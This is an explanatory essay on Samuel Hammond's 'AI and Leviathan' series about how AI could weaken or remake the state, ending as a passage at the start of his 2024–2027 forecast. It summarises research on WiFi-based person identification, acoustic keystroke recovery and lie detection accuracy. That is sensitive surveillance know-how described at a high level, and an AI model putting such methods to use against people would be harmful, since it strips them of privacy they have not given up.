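# Samuel Hammond's "AI and Leviathan": how AI could break up or remake the state

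## The essays and the theory of the state behind them

"AI and Leviathan" is a series of three essays by the economist Samuel Hammond about how artificial intelligence could change what governments can do, and whether liberal democracy would survive the change. The title refers to *Leviathan* (1651), in which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people who do not trust one another need a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace. Hammond published the essays in his Substack newsletter, Second Best, in August and September 2023. He was then a senior economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that works in both Silicon Valley and Washington.

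Hammond is Canadian, and he came to AI from social policy. He worked on regional development for the Canadian government and then directed social policy at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank. The foundation was still called the Lincoln Network when it hired him. Its announcement, *Lincoln Welcomes Samuel Hammond as Senior Economist*, already listed among his subjects the effect of AI on American institutions and state capacity, meaning a government's ability to tax, enforce law, gather information and deliver services. He was the foundation's chief economist by February 2025, when he testified to a House committee about science funding (Hammond 2025, *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond*). He now also directs its AI policy, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's profile *Samuel Hammond* (2026).

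In Part I of *AI and Leviathan* (23 August 2023), Hammond compares AI to x-ray glasses that anyone can buy, and to the printing press. Part II (28 August) contains most of his theory of the state. In Part III (11 September), he describes a "default path" to about 2045, on which the US government barely adapts and private companies take over much of its work. He also promises a Part IV on what a better outcome would look like, but he seems never to have published it. TechFreedom's March 2024 podcast episode about the series, *AI and State Capacity*, links to only three parts, and the latest posts in Reletter's *Second Best* listing, which runs to August 2026, are on other subjects.

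Hammond argues that AI's indirect effects on institutions matter at least as much as the harm AI systems could do directly. He thinks these effects put liberal democracy on a "knife edge" between state collapse, as slow governments lose ground to faster private organisations, and what he calls an AI Leviathan, a state that restores order through AI-run surveillance and social control. He uses the internet as a precedent. Around 2000, people concerned about internet safety worried about identity theft and child exploitation. Few foresaw the Arab Spring, or the Chinese government's decision, after watching the uprisings in Cairo and Tunis, to invest more heavily in online surveillance. Because the same technology weakened some states and strengthened another, Hammond does not claim that it affects every state the same way. His complaint is that policymakers are focusing on the wrong problems.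 In a 2023 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI and Institutional Disruption*, he said he expected that within the decade AI would in principle be able to learn anything humans do, and complained that a senator had responded to such forecasts by asking about music royalties.

### The quarrel of 2023

The series came out during a public dispute over how fast AI should spread. Earlier that year, a group of technologists including Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak had called for a six-month halt to the training of large models, a demand Hammond discussed in an essay for the journal American Affairs. Others wanted a licensing system, which Hammond calls an "FDA for AI models" after the US agency that approves drugs. The "effective accelerationists", or e/acc, opposed these proposals and wanted to build AI quickly and release it as open source, so that anyone could download and modify it.

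Hammond put himself between the camps, though nearer the accelerationists. He opposed a pause and broadly shared the optimism of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, but accepted that the most powerful models would need some new oversight. He disagreed with George Hotz, the programmer he named as the purest example of the open-source instinct, about its consequences. Hammond argued that if dangerous capabilities spread faster than defences against them, frightened governments would crack down, and the accelerationists would have helped to bring about the AI Leviathan they fear most.

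Hammond knew the accelerationists' ideas first-hand. He was an anarchist as a teenager, and he read the libertarian David Friedman and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He also admired the Extropians, an online circle of the 1990s and 2000s that debated superintelligence, life extension and how to govern Mars. In 2015 he moved to Washington for a fellowship at the Mercatus Center, which had a reputation as a home for "analytical anarchists". An argument about costs changed his mind.

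Hammond concluded that anarchy tends to produce states. If the state dissolved into small jurisdictions that people joined by choice, each would still have to bargain with its neighbours, enforce agreements across borders and defend itself. Jurisdictions that merged, harmonised their laws and pooled their armies would do all this more efficiently, and could conquer those that refused to join. After enough mergers and conquests, centralised states would return, much as Europe's kingdoms and principalities consolidated into nation-states after the arrival of printing.

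However, Hammond said the argument holds only "absent dramatic technological change", and much of the series depends on that condition. If AI makes bargaining and enforcement cheap enough, small jurisdictions lose much of their reason to merge, which weakens the argument that turned him away from anarchism. He can therefore treat the break-up of the state as a serious forecast even though he no longer holds it up as an ideal.

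### Hobbes and the danger of other people

Hobbes, writing in the wake of the English Civil War, reasoned that where no common power exists, even peaceable people have reason to fear each other, since almost anyone can kill almost anyone else by stealth or with allies. Some will attack first to protect themselves. Nobody will plant or build much, because nobody can count on keeping the result. Everyone would be better off submitting to a sovereign who punishes attackers.

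Hammond restates this in economic terms as a negative externality, a harm that one person's action causes to others who did not agree to it. Each person's freedom of action carries some risk for everyone nearby. When individuals can do little damage, neighbours can live with the risk or settle matters among themselves. As technology gives individuals more power, their actions collide more often and more seriously, and a society tends to end up with either civil conflict or harsh enforcement.

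On this account, the case for a sovereign is a matter of degree. A town where the worst a stranger can do is steal a bicycle needs less policing than one where a stranger can culture a pathogen. But technology strengthens the case only if it increases the power to harm faster than the power to protect. It also produces better locks and vaccines, which shrink the externality. Hammond regards the balance between harm and protection as unsettled for AI, and in Part I he urges speeding up defensive uses.

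Hammond's second lesson from Hobbes, which many libertarians would resist, is that modern liberty required strong government. In medieval Europe, he argues, liberty in the fuller sense belonged to great estates, as a lord's right to govern his own land. Individual rights under impersonal law came later, with centralised states that could tax and administer. On this account, liberal democracy is the by-product of a particular state of technology and may not last if that technology changes.

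### Coase and the size of government

Hobbes gives a reason to have a sovereign but little guidance on what the sovereign should do, such as whether it should run schools. To explain the scope of the state, Hammond turns to Ronald Coase, the British economist who asked in 1937 why companies exist. A car maker could in principle buy every component and every hour of labour from outsiders, but it would have to find suppliers, haggle, write contracts, check the work and perhaps go to court. Coase's answer was that companies exist because of these burdens, which economists call transaction costs. Where they are high, a company does better to hire staff and give orders.

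Hammond applies the same reasoning to government. Some things, such as national defence, are close to pure public goods, which private sellers struggle to charge for. Others could be private in theory, but too many people would have to bargain over them. A government could create property rights in clean air and let factories and residents negotiate, but when thousands of parties are involved, taxing the pollution is far cheaper. Common time zones and units of measurement save similar costs. On this view, government grew partly because industrial society gave people more to negotiate about.

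A made-up example shows how the boundary can move. A city needs its streets cleaned. A contractor would charge 80, and checking the work would cost the city another 30, for a total of 110. The city's own staff would cost 100, so the city keeps the job in-house. Cameras then cut the cost of checking to 5. Contracting now costs 85, so the city hires the contractor.

But the cameras can also watch city employees. Suppose 30 of the original 100 was spent on supervising them, and this also falls to 5. In-house cleaning now costs 75, so the city has no reason to contract it out. The city can now also justify another service that has the same costs but is worth only 90 to residents. Cheaper monitoring can therefore shrink or enlarge a government, and which happens depends heavily on whom the new technology makes easier to watch.

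Hammond concedes a weakness in the analogy between companies and states. A company that draws its boundary in the wrong place loses money and may close. Governments face slower and more indirect pressure from bondholders, voters, and capital and workers that can leave, and in extreme cases from revolt or secession, so a state can stay the wrong size for decades. Hammond can use Coase's theory to infer the direction of the pressure on an institution but not when it will give way, and a forecast with dates requires both.

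### Railroads, telegraphs and federal officials

For historical evidence, Hammond relies on *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, a working paper by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso that appeared in the same month as Part II. They studied the growth of the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905, using the fact that railroads and telegraph lines reached different places at different times. In the final version (Mastrorocco and Teso 2026), they base their estimates on railroads alone.

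Their subject is the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to do what you want when you cannot fully observe them. Politicians in early nineteenth-century Washington could not see what a customs collector did in a distant port, and some collectors undervalued imports to attract ships and increase their own fees. The politicians coped by appointing friends and party loyalists, which kept the government small because they had a limited number of friends they could trust.

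Mastrorocco and Teso digitised 15,801 pages of federal staff registers, covering 304,441 civilian employees outside the postal service. Their count rises from 917 employees in 1817 to 79,835 in 1905. For each decade, they calculated the fastest journey from Washington to every county by rail, water and stagecoach, and asked whether federal officials appeared where the journey became shorter.

Railroads also bring people and taxable trade, which attract government for other reasons. Mastrorocco and Teso therefore compared counties with similar railroad building and similar gains in access to markets, but different changes in travel time to the capital. For example, neither Medina County nor Adams County in Ohio gained any track between 1840 and 1850, and their access to markets improved equally, but the journey to Washington became 20 percent shorter from Medina and only 4 percent shorter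 from Adams. The researchers also tested travel times to eight other cities, including New York and Chicago, and found that these made no difference to the federal presence.

Cutting the travel time to Washington by one standard deviation (on a logarithmic scale) raised the chance that a county had any federal employee by 10 percentage points, about a third of the average. The estimates imply that if travel times had stayed at their 1820 level, 404 fewer counties (24 percent) would have had a federal presence in 1900–05.

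Several findings suggest that monitoring was a cause. The effect was concentrated in the tax-collecting bureaus, where corruption is a particular danger. In better-connected counties, staff turnover was lower and fewer colleagues shared a surname, which suggests less reliance on personal ties. Mastrorocco and Teso accept that faster communication may also have helped by letting headquarters solve local problems. But if that were the whole explanation, there should have been less authority in the field, and they found that Washington posted more managers there.

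This is good evidence for Hammond's point that monitoring costs help determine the size of a state. It also counts somewhat against his forecast that government will retreat, since in this case cheaper monitoring made the state bigger. Hammond recognises this difficulty and leaves the direction open. He says AI might let regulators write very detailed rules, or might automate compliance so thoroughly that agencies need few staff. He expects liberal governments to lose ground anyway, because constitutional rights limit what they may monitor and because private organisations adopt AI faster. The history of the railroads offers no evidence for either reason. The study is also about a government monitoring its own officials, whereas much of Hammond's worry is about governments and companies monitoring everyone else.

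### The narrow corridor

Hammond uses the "narrow corridor" of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to distinguish state growth that leaves citizens freer from state growth that crushes them. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) describes the corridor as a region on a chart that plots the power of society against the power of the state. Liberty survives where the two are roughly in balance and grow together. Acemoglu and Robinson call a state in that region a Shackled Leviathan, and Britain is a standard example. They call a state that dominates society, as in China, a Despotic Leviathan. An Absent Leviathan, such as Somalia, barely exists as a state, while a Paper Leviathan has a constitution and ministries but cannot enforce its authority.

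Hammond compares Switzerland and Afghanistan. Both are mountainous and have strong local loyalties, and neither has had a dominating central government. Switzerland divides power among 26 cantons and ranks near the top of indices of freedom. In Afghanistan, clan networks and terrain that shelters insurgents left a weak state and constant violence, and the Taliban could offer order as a last resort. So a weak central government does not by itself make people free. Hammond credits the Swiss with a hidden order beneath their decentralisation, but he does not explain how they acquired it, which is what a reformer would most want to know.

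The framework maps onto the two dangers in Hammond's thesis. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) later made the connection explicit in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, arguing that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, could push societies towards a Despotic Leviathan through surveillance, or towards an Absent one as states lose legitimacy to private actors. The "constrained AI Leviathan" that Hammond saved for Part IV closely resembles the Shackled Leviathan.

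Placing a real country on the chart is harder. Acemoglu and Robinson did not plot any country's path in their book. When Songhori had four AI models score twelve countries by decade, the scores differed most for the United States, especially on how fast its state had grown. Hammond worries mainly about the United States, and without an agreed measure it is hard to say how close the country is to either edge.

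In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the corridor also widens as state and society both become stronger, because liberty is then easier to sustain. If AI strengthened governments and citizens at a similar pace, a country could end up further from both dangers than it started. Hammond's pessimism depends on one side gaining power faster than the other. He expects private groups to gain first, and governments to be tempted by total control once they notice.

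## How widespread AI could lead to disorder or mass surveillance

Hammond expects the trouble to start with information people already give off without noticing. How people walk, type and move their faces gives clues about who they are and what they are doing, and until recently nobody could read most of these clues. In Part I he calls AI a microscope that raises the "information resolution of the universe". By his account, software can already identify people by their gait, recover typed text from the sound of a keyboard, detect people through walls from the way their bodies disturb WiFi signals, and detect lies from a picture of a face.

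Hammond explained in the Cognitive Revolution interview that training a neural network means shrinking the gap between its predictions and the data, and that a large enough network will use almost any regularity in the data to do so. Old recordings therefore reveal more as models improve. For example, a better model might recover a password that someone typed during a recorded Zoom call years ago.

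However, a network can extract only information that is in the data. Gaits differ between people in fairly stable ways, but it is much less clear that lying produces equally stable facial signs.

### What the sensors can do

The WiFi claim has held up best. Modern WiFi devices regularly report to the router how its signal reached them, so that the router can aim its beam. These reports travel unencrypted, and a person walking through the room alters them. In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) used ordinary hardware to record 197 volunteers and identified them from the reports with 99.5 percent accuracy. An attacker would still need earlier recordings of the people they wanted to recognise.

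Reconstructing a body's position is harder. In rooms it had not been trained on, the system in *WiFi-JEPA* (2026) misplaced joints by 25 to 43 centimetres on average, half the error of the method it was compared with. According to *Breaking Coordinate Overfitting* (2026), earlier systems had in effect memorised where the WiFi devices stood. The method in that paper cut the error to about 18 centimetres on an unfamiliar layout, which is accurate enough to tell roughly how someone is standing but far from a detailed image.

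Attacks that identify keystrokes by their sound show a similar pattern. *Improving Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards Using Transformers and Large Language Models* (2025) improved on earlier results by 5 percent for phone recordings and 5.9 percent for Zoom recordings, but used the same data. Maurya (2026), in *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards*, tested recordings from 37 laptop keyboards. Strong models lost about 40 percentage points of accuracy on keyboards that were not in their training data, because they had largely learned the sound of the keyboard rather than of the individual keys. A new training method reduced the loss to under 18 points. A language model then corrected many of the remaining errors by choosing likely words, which works better for emails than for random passwords.

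### Lie detection

Hammond's claims about lie detection went well beyond the evidence. Part I gives an accuracy above 93 percent for a lie test based on a snapshot of a face, and in the interview he said systems were already over 95 percent accurate on video. *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest to build lie detectors that work on unfamiliar footage. The best of the 21 teams reached 62.4 percent, while the paper puts unaided people at about 54 percent, barely better than chance.

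*SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the next contest, in which the winner scored 71.35 percent. The next two teams scored about 57 percent, and their other results suggest they caught hardly any of the liars. The winning team turned measurements of facial muscles into written descriptions and had a large language model interpret them, so general progress in AI may raise the score.

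In *DecepGPT*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested deception detectors on three collections of clips. The detectors scored 61 to 73 percent when trained and tested on the same collection, but only 60 percent on average when tested on a collection left out of training. On clips from four national versions of the television game *To Tell the Truth*, a detector trained on one country's version averaged under 58 percent on the others.

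A lie detector can seem more accurate than it is on a small collection of clips, because it may pick up accidental patterns. One standard collection has 121 courtroom clips of only 56 people, with labels based on trial outcomes. Lie detection from words has the same weakness. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) found that researchers had tested only 24 percent of such models on an independent sample, and that accuracy can fall to chance on a different kind of lie.

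Even Hammond's figure would not be good enough for screening crowds. If ten of 10,000 travellers were lying about something dangerous, a detector that was right 93 percent of the time about both liars and honest people would catch nine of the ten, but it would also flag about 700 honest travellers. At 71 percent, it would catch seven liars and flag nearly 2,900 honest travellers. In Part II, Hammond imagines detectors that are 99.999 percent reliable. Those would change policing, because they would produce only about one false alarm in ten such crowds. No detector in the contests comes close to that reliability. A poor detector can still do harm if an employer or a border agency trusts it.

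### The x-ray glasses

Hammond uses a thought experiment to illustrate what might happen once such tools are cheap. He imagines that everyone can suddenly buy ordinary-looking glasses that let them see through walls and clothing, even in old photographs. People could then see into a house without breaking in, and a society that relies on walls and clothes for privacy would be poorly suited to the new conditions.

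Hammond sees three ways to respond to x-ray glasses. People could change their norms and stop minding nudity and the loss of privacy. They could build defences, such as lead-lined underwear and shielded walls. Or the state could ban the glasses and set up an "x-ray Leviathan" to inspect people's eyewear and punish offenders. He expects some mixture of these, and rules out a society where everyone agrees not to use the glasses.

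A game between two neighbours shows why. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | Ben abstains | Ben wears the glasses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann abstains** | Ann 3, Ben 3 | Ann 0, Ben 4 |
| **Ann wears the glasses** | Ann 4, Ben 0 | Ann 1, Ben 1 |

If Ben abstains, Ann gets 4 by wearing the glasses and 3 by abstaining. If Ben wears them, she gets 1 by wearing them and 0 by abstaining. Each does better with the glasses whatever the other does, so both wear them and get 1. They would each have got 3 if both had abstained. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

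Real neighbours often escape such dilemmas because they meet again and can punish anyone who cheats, but only if they know who cheated. The glasses Hammond describes look like ordinary ones, and passive WiFi eavesdropping is just as hard to notice.

Enforcing a ban on the glasses can require harsh penalties or intrusive inspections. In the table, wearing them gains each neighbour 1 point whatever the other does, so a ban works only if the expected penalty is greater than 1. If inspectors catch one wearer in twenty, the penalty must exceed 20 points, five times the best outcome in the table. A state that wants milder penalties has to catch a larger share of wearers, which means inspecting more homes and faces. The other two responses need no inspectors. Shielded walls remove the gain from looking, and relaxed norms reduce the harm of being seen.

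Hammond would like defence to be the easiest path. Engineers have shown that adding random noise to the signal makes WiFi sensing much less accurate, but Todt and colleagues warn that the planned industry standard for WiFi sensing has no privacy protections. The difficulty here is getting manufacturers to adopt the defence.

### The minority rule and September 11

Hammond expects dangerous misuse of AI to be rare, but he thinks it may still be enough to change the rules for everybody. He borrows the essayist Nassim Taleb's "minority rule", which holds that a small, inflexible minority can set the rules for a flexible majority. For instance, fewer than 2 percent of Americans have a peanut allergy, but many shared spaces ban peanuts.

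Small risks add up quickly as a group grows. Suppose, again for illustration, that one person in 10,000 would misuse a tool, independently of everyone else. The chance that a crowd of 10,000 contains no such person is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 37 percent, so the chance that it contains at least one is about 63 percent. That chance is about 1 percent for a group of 100 and over 99 percent for a stadium of 50,000. This is why Hammond expects more and more shared spaces to operate like airports.

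The peanut comparison overlooks the size of the sacrifice, though. The majority gives way on peanuts because doing without them is easy, but giving up privacy is much harder. Whether people will accept that depends on how much damage one person can do by misusing AI and how frightened the public is.

Hammond's historical example is mostly about fear. In September 2001, 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people. Letters containing anthrax killed five more that autumn, and in December an airline passenger tried to light a bomb in his shoe. The United States responded in all three of the ways Hammond describes. The government fortified airports and borders, passed the Patriot Act and paid for new surveillance, and the public got used to the security rituals.

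"In retrospect, we over-reacted," Hammond writes of the response to the September 11 attacks. The risk from terrorism was small compared with everyday dangers, and he cites an estimate that fear of flying led to 1,600 additional road deaths in the following year. The fear has faded, but the security measures remain, and governments have extended some of them to domestic threats.

This concession makes his forecast more plausible, because it suggests that a few shocking attacks may be enough for a surveillance state to grow, even if the overall threat is not large. The measures can then outlast the attacks. The concession also weakens any argument that such a state would be justified. If the response to the 2001 attacks was excessive, the response to the first serious AI attack could be too.

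Part I also describes a more pleasant possibility, in which AI makes airport security invisible again. Cameras would check each face against a list of known suspects and look for warning signs in expressions and body language. Matching faces to a list is practical, but detecting bad intent from expressions and body language is more doubtful, given the poor record of lie detectors.

### What to release, and when

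Hammond therefore warns that unrestricted open-source release could provoke a crackdown. He agrees with supporters of open source that open models are an essential check on monopoly by the state or a few companies. But a technology that gives one person more freedom can leave everyone less free once they all have it. He compares AI to guns. The American right to bear arms gives individuals more freedom, but he also sees a kind of freedom in England, where the police can mostly go unarmed.

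Hammond would delay only some AI releases. In the interview he said that an open language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) was no threat and probably helped safety research. He objected to the rapid release of narrower tools, such as a model that could detect lies with 99 percent accuracy or one that could see through walls using WiFi. He accepts that such tools will spread eventually, because the computing power they need keeps getting cheaper, but delay would give people time to build defences.

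Withholding the models may not gain much time. The WiFi identification attack uses a common type of neural network and equipment that anyone can buy, so a capable programmer could probably rebuild it from the published method. Researchers would have to keep their methods secret too. But Todt and colleagues published theirs partly to warn people of a weakness before the new standard spreads it further, and secrecy would have slowed router makers as well as attackers. Hammond's case for delay is stronger where a tool is hard to rebuild and its makers can warn the people who need to prepare.

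### Printing and the English Civil War

The printing press is Hammond's main historical evidence that a state can break when information becomes easy to produce and spread. Printing had existed for almost two centuries when the English Civil War began, but he argues that the war came just as printed output took off. Religious dissenters could find one another and organise against the Church, while Parliament challenged the king's authority, and the conflict escalated into mass violence and the king's execution. In Part III, Hammond assumes that AI will be at least as destabilising as the printing press.

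Some of Hammond's dates are wrong. He says Parliament's control of the press collapsed in 1643, and in the interview he put the collapse at around 1634. The old licensing system lapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the royal court that enforced it. Fighting between king and Parliament began in 1642, and Parliament brought licensing back in June 1643. Hammond also dates the birth of English journalism to the Oxford Gazette, which first appeared in 1665, long after the war, but weekly newsbooks about Parliament had been on sale since late 1641.

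The correct dates help Hammond in one way, since they put the surge of print before the fighting. George Thomason, a London bookseller who collected the pamphlets of the time, kept about 700 items from 1641 and almost 2,000 from 1642. But the dates also suggest that the political crisis came first and freed the presses. Charles I had ruled for eleven years without a Parliament. He provoked a revolt in Scotland by imposing a new prayer book, and then had to summon Parliament to pay for an army. That Parliament abolished the Star Chamber. A rising in Ireland in October 1641 then forced the question of who should command the troops. The historian Conrad Russell attributed much of the conflict to the difficulty of ruling three kingdoms with different churches. Print spread and hardened quarrels that had other causes.

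Hammond illustrates the take-off in printing with a graph from *The Welfare Impact of a New Good*, a 2011 paper in which the economist Jeremiah Dittmar measured how much readers gained as books became cheaper. In other work, Dittmar found that European cities with a press by 1500 grew about 60 percentage points faster over the next century than similar cities without one. This is good evidence that printing mattered economically, but it does not test whether printing causes civil wars.

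The Reformation would have been a better example for Hammond. The economist Jared Rubin found in 2014 that cities with a printing press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. That fits the view that cheap print helps dissenters organise. The English case suggests that cheap print does the most damage where authority is already failing.

The history of printing is little help in predicting how fast AI could disrupt the state. Hammond said in *The Narrow Path*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode, that he expects the AI transition to happen much faster. He may well be right, but printing took two centuries to reach its supposed breaking point, so it isn't evidence for a fast transition. The disorder that followed printing also didn't end in permanent control. Press licensing in England lapsed for good in 1695, and later governments came to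 tolerate newspapers.

### China and the AI Leviathan

In Part I, Hammond imagines the AI Leviathan as a single global power modeled on China, with a social credit system. He cites China's response to the Arab Spring as a precedent. In February 2011, anonymous posts called for a Chinese "Jasmine Revolution", named after the Tunisian uprising. Police flooded the proposed meeting places and detained activists.

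Much of China's system of surveillance and internet firewalls is older than Hammond said in the interview, where he dated it to this period. China began its main project for policing the internet in the late 1990s, and it blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009, after riots in Xinjiang. The Chinese government already had these tools when the Arab Spring gave it a reason to expand them. Tunisia and Egypt also censored the internet, but they had far less control than China over the networks and platforms their citizens used.

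Hammond's evidence on AI is a set of draft Chinese rules for services like ChatGPT, which would have required identity checks on users and security reviews, and banned content that undermined state power or national unity. The final rules had replaced this draft on 15 August 2023, before he published Part II on 28 August. They kept the political bans but dropped the separate clause on users' real identities (other Chinese law still required identity checks) and limited security reviews to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They also exempted AI that companies and researchers develop without offering it to the public. The government was trying to control political speech without holding back its own AI industry, a more selective approach than Hammond's summary suggests.

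More recent evidence shows AI being used in surveillance. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to debug and promote a tool for monitoring protests on foreign social media, supposedly for Chinese security services. That October, it described a user who wanted help planning a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of trips by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. In December 2025, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, described how Chinese authorities use AI in censorship, policing, courts and prisons.

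These reports document use and ambition better than results. The best evidence on results is *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 study by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues. They found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. This supports Hammond's view that AI can strengthen an authoritarian state. China's social credit system is a weaker example because it has no single score that ranks every citizen. It consists largely of blacklists, such as those of people who ignore court judgments, and records of whether companies obey regulations.

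### Surveillance from below

Hammond thinks Americans could end up under constant watch even without a government like China's. In the interview he described a "bottom-up Leviathan" that people build from Ring doorbell cameras and Alexa assistants. They buy each device voluntarily and for an ordinary purpose, such as catching parcel thieves.

AI removes the need for someone to watch the footage. A camera's owner could ask a model whether anyone on camera is committing a crime. Such models are also harder to fool than older filters. People on YouTube learned to write "unalived" for "murdered" to get past software that looked for particular words, but a language model recognises the meaning. In Part III, Hammond imagines neighbourhoods with hundreds of linked cameras that recognise a known burglar's walk and alert residents.

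Hammond said that such a system could be more oppressive than a state's, because people might have nobody to ask to change the rules. In 2025 he told the Center for Humane Technology that some kind of surveillance state was probably inevitable, and that the real questions were what limits it would have and who would govern it. Private networks make those questions harder, because a customer who dislikes a camera company's rules can cancel the service, but a neighbour who never signed up still appears in the footage.

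## How private services would replace government, and the forecast to 2045

The neighbourhood camera network is part of a larger shift that Hammond expects from public to private authority. He expects liberal governments to lose ground because the law restrains them more than it restrains companies and because they adopt new tools more slowly, but he expects China's government to come out stronger. In 2025 he told the Center for Humane Technology that AI would help security agencies collect more data while also giving ordinary people the powers of a CIA agent.

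### What holds liberal governments back

In the 2023 interview that The Cognitive Revolution reposted, Hammond said that liberal societies have close social control but leave it to competing private bodies. A shop can throw out a customer for what they say, and a comedy club can take their phone at the door, but an American city could not do either to people on its streets. If AI makes close monitoring more useful, Hammond expects most of the new monitoring to be private too.

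Hammond's example in Part II is a lie detector that works. He argues that the police could not simply use it on a suspect, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves. The amendment does not bind most private organisations. A federal law forbids employers to require lie-detector tests, but Hammond thinks it would be unenforceable once employers could test employees by secretly recording their faces.

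The contrast between private companies and the state is less sharp than Hammond suggests. The law on lie detectors exempts government agencies, so it restricts private employers more than the state. The Fifth Amendment covers testimony but not physical evidence such as fingerprints, and it is unclear which category a reading of someone's face would fall into. Private surveillance can also extend state surveillance as well as replace it, because governments can buy data that they could not easily collect themselves. A report to the US Director of National Intelligence, declassified in 2023, described intelligence agencies buying large amounts of commercial data about Americans.

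Hammond's other reason is that companies can adopt AI faster than government can. A friend of his at the Federal Trade Commission worked in a team of 30 that policed competition across the whole pharmaceutical industry, and was reading 40,000 subpoenaed emails by hand. A language model could already have picked out the worst examples in 2023, and Hammond expected the company's lawyers to use one. He saw few technical barriers to agencies using AI, since Microsoft was adding it to software that most of them already had. But when a machine takes over someone's task, a company can give that person new work more quickly than an agency can, because government jobs are harder to change.

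Gallup polling shows a smaller gap than this suggests. In late 2025, 43 percent of public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, compared with 41 percent in the private sector, according to Semafor's *More employees are using AI, survey finds*. About 25 percent of private-sector employees used it frequently, compared with 21 percent in the public sector. Overall public-sector use had been only 17 percent in mid-2023, just before Hammond wrote, according to Smart Cities Dive.

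However, someone who uses a chatbot to edit an email twice a year counts as a user, whereas Hammond's argument is about whole organisations changing how they work. Polling on organisational change supports his argument better. Only 37 percent of public employees said their organisation had a clear AI strategy, and Gallup found that government still lagged behind the leading private industries.

### Airports and taxis

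Hammond uses the airport as his model of private order. Travellers consent to face scans and searches by choosing to fly, though they would resent them on the street. The airport is a kind of landlord that leaves most of the work to contractors. In Part III he argues that private organisations are well placed to provide security because they owe people fewer rights than a government does and can exclude anyone who rejects their terms. He adds that competition and explicit contracts make them easier to trust.

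Airport security is an awkward example, though. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American airlines hired private companies to screen passengers. The attacks frightened the public, and Congress gave the job to a new federal agency, which still does it at most US airports. If the first serious AI attack had the same effect, the result would look more like the AI Leviathan than a world of private enclaves.

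Ride-hailing fits Hammond's argument better. Cities used to license taxis and control fares partly because passengers could not judge a stranger's driving or shop around at the kerb. Apps made it easy to find a car, agree a price and keep track of drivers. Hammond calls the result a "regime change in micro", and says that in markets like New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years.

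Hammond is right that ride-hailing apps displaced taxis in New York, but he exaggerates the speed. Dey, Tirtha and colleagues (2022) found in *Transformation of Ridehailing in New York City* that the apps' share of trips rose from 13 percent in 2015 to 70 percent in 2018, so the combined share of yellow and green taxis fell from 87 percent to 30 percent. The apps had reached 74 percent by 2019, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Number of Monthly Trips by for Hire Services, New York City*. Hines (2026) told the city council in *The Preliminary Budget for Fiscal Year 2027* that New Yorkers took over 320 million trips in 2025, including 243 million with Uber or Lyft and 28 million in other pre-booked cars. That leaves about 49 million trips for taxis, or 15 percent, which is still more than a tenth.

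Hammond also says private platforms took over governance of the market from a public commission. But the commission still exists, and the platforms need its permission to operate. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists over 82,000 licensed vehicles that work for Uber and Lyft. Drivers must give fingerprints and pass a drug test. In 2025 the commission raised drivers' minimum pay and limited the companies' power to lock them out of the apps. Hines credits the pay rules with helping to raise full-time app drivers' median hourly earnings, before expenses, from $46 in 2019 to $61.

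The apps may even have made some of this regulation easier, because a minimum payment for every trip requires a record of every trip, which the companies already collect and the commission can demand. The city lost its old method of control but found another within a few years, an outcome Hammond's default path mostly leaves out.

### Techno-feudalism and the freedom to leave

Hammond expects the same change across much of government. Companies, cities and clubs would sell their members security against AI misuse, along with schooling, health care and dispute resolution. He calls the result techno-feudalism, and Part III is subtitled *A Timeline of Our Techno-Feudalist Future* (Macro Musings podcast, 2023). He uses the term descriptively and says some people would prefer such a world.

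Food safety shows how private services might replace government ones. A government inspector may visit a commercial farm once every few years. A private underwriter could install cameras with software that monitors the conveyor belt all day and raises an alarm if someone sneezes on it. Shoppers would come to trust the underwriter's stamp more than the government's, and farms would pay for it. The public inspectorate could still formally exist long after people had stopped relying on it.

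The interview first appeared as the Future of Life Institute's *Samuel Hammond on AGI and Institutional Disruption* (2023). Its host, Gus Docker, objected that people would still have a choice. Someone who dislikes Walmart's rules can go to Target, and governments could protect that right. Hammond agreed that this is the best defence of the liberal model. People tolerate Uber's passenger ratings, he said, because Lyft exists. A score becomes oppressive when it is the only one and follows a person from one part of life to another.

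He added that it is a matter of degree, and the degree has changed in New York. Dey and colleagues counted four app companies there, including Juno and Via, but by 2025 the commission licensed only Uber and Lyft in its high-volume category.

A provider's freedom to refuse customers is a bigger difficulty, and Hammond's own work on insurance explains why. An insurer might have equal numbers of careful drivers, who cost it $200 a year each, and reckless ones, who cost it $1,000. It breaks even by charging everyone $600. If a rival with better data identifies the careful drivers and offers them cover for $250, they leave, and the first insurer has to charge the reckless drivers $1,000.

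Hammond expects AI to encourage this kind of sorting well beyond insurance, so that people with excellent records gather in the same communities. A private city that admitted only low-risk residents would be cheap to police, and the people it rejected would share the cost of policing one another. Being able to choose among providers helps people only if a provider will accept them, whereas a government generally has to keep its citizens.

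### 2024 to 2027: the open internet closes

In Part III, Hammond imagines how private services would come to replace government in the United States if the government itself barely changed. He presents the dates as informed speculation, useful for planning.

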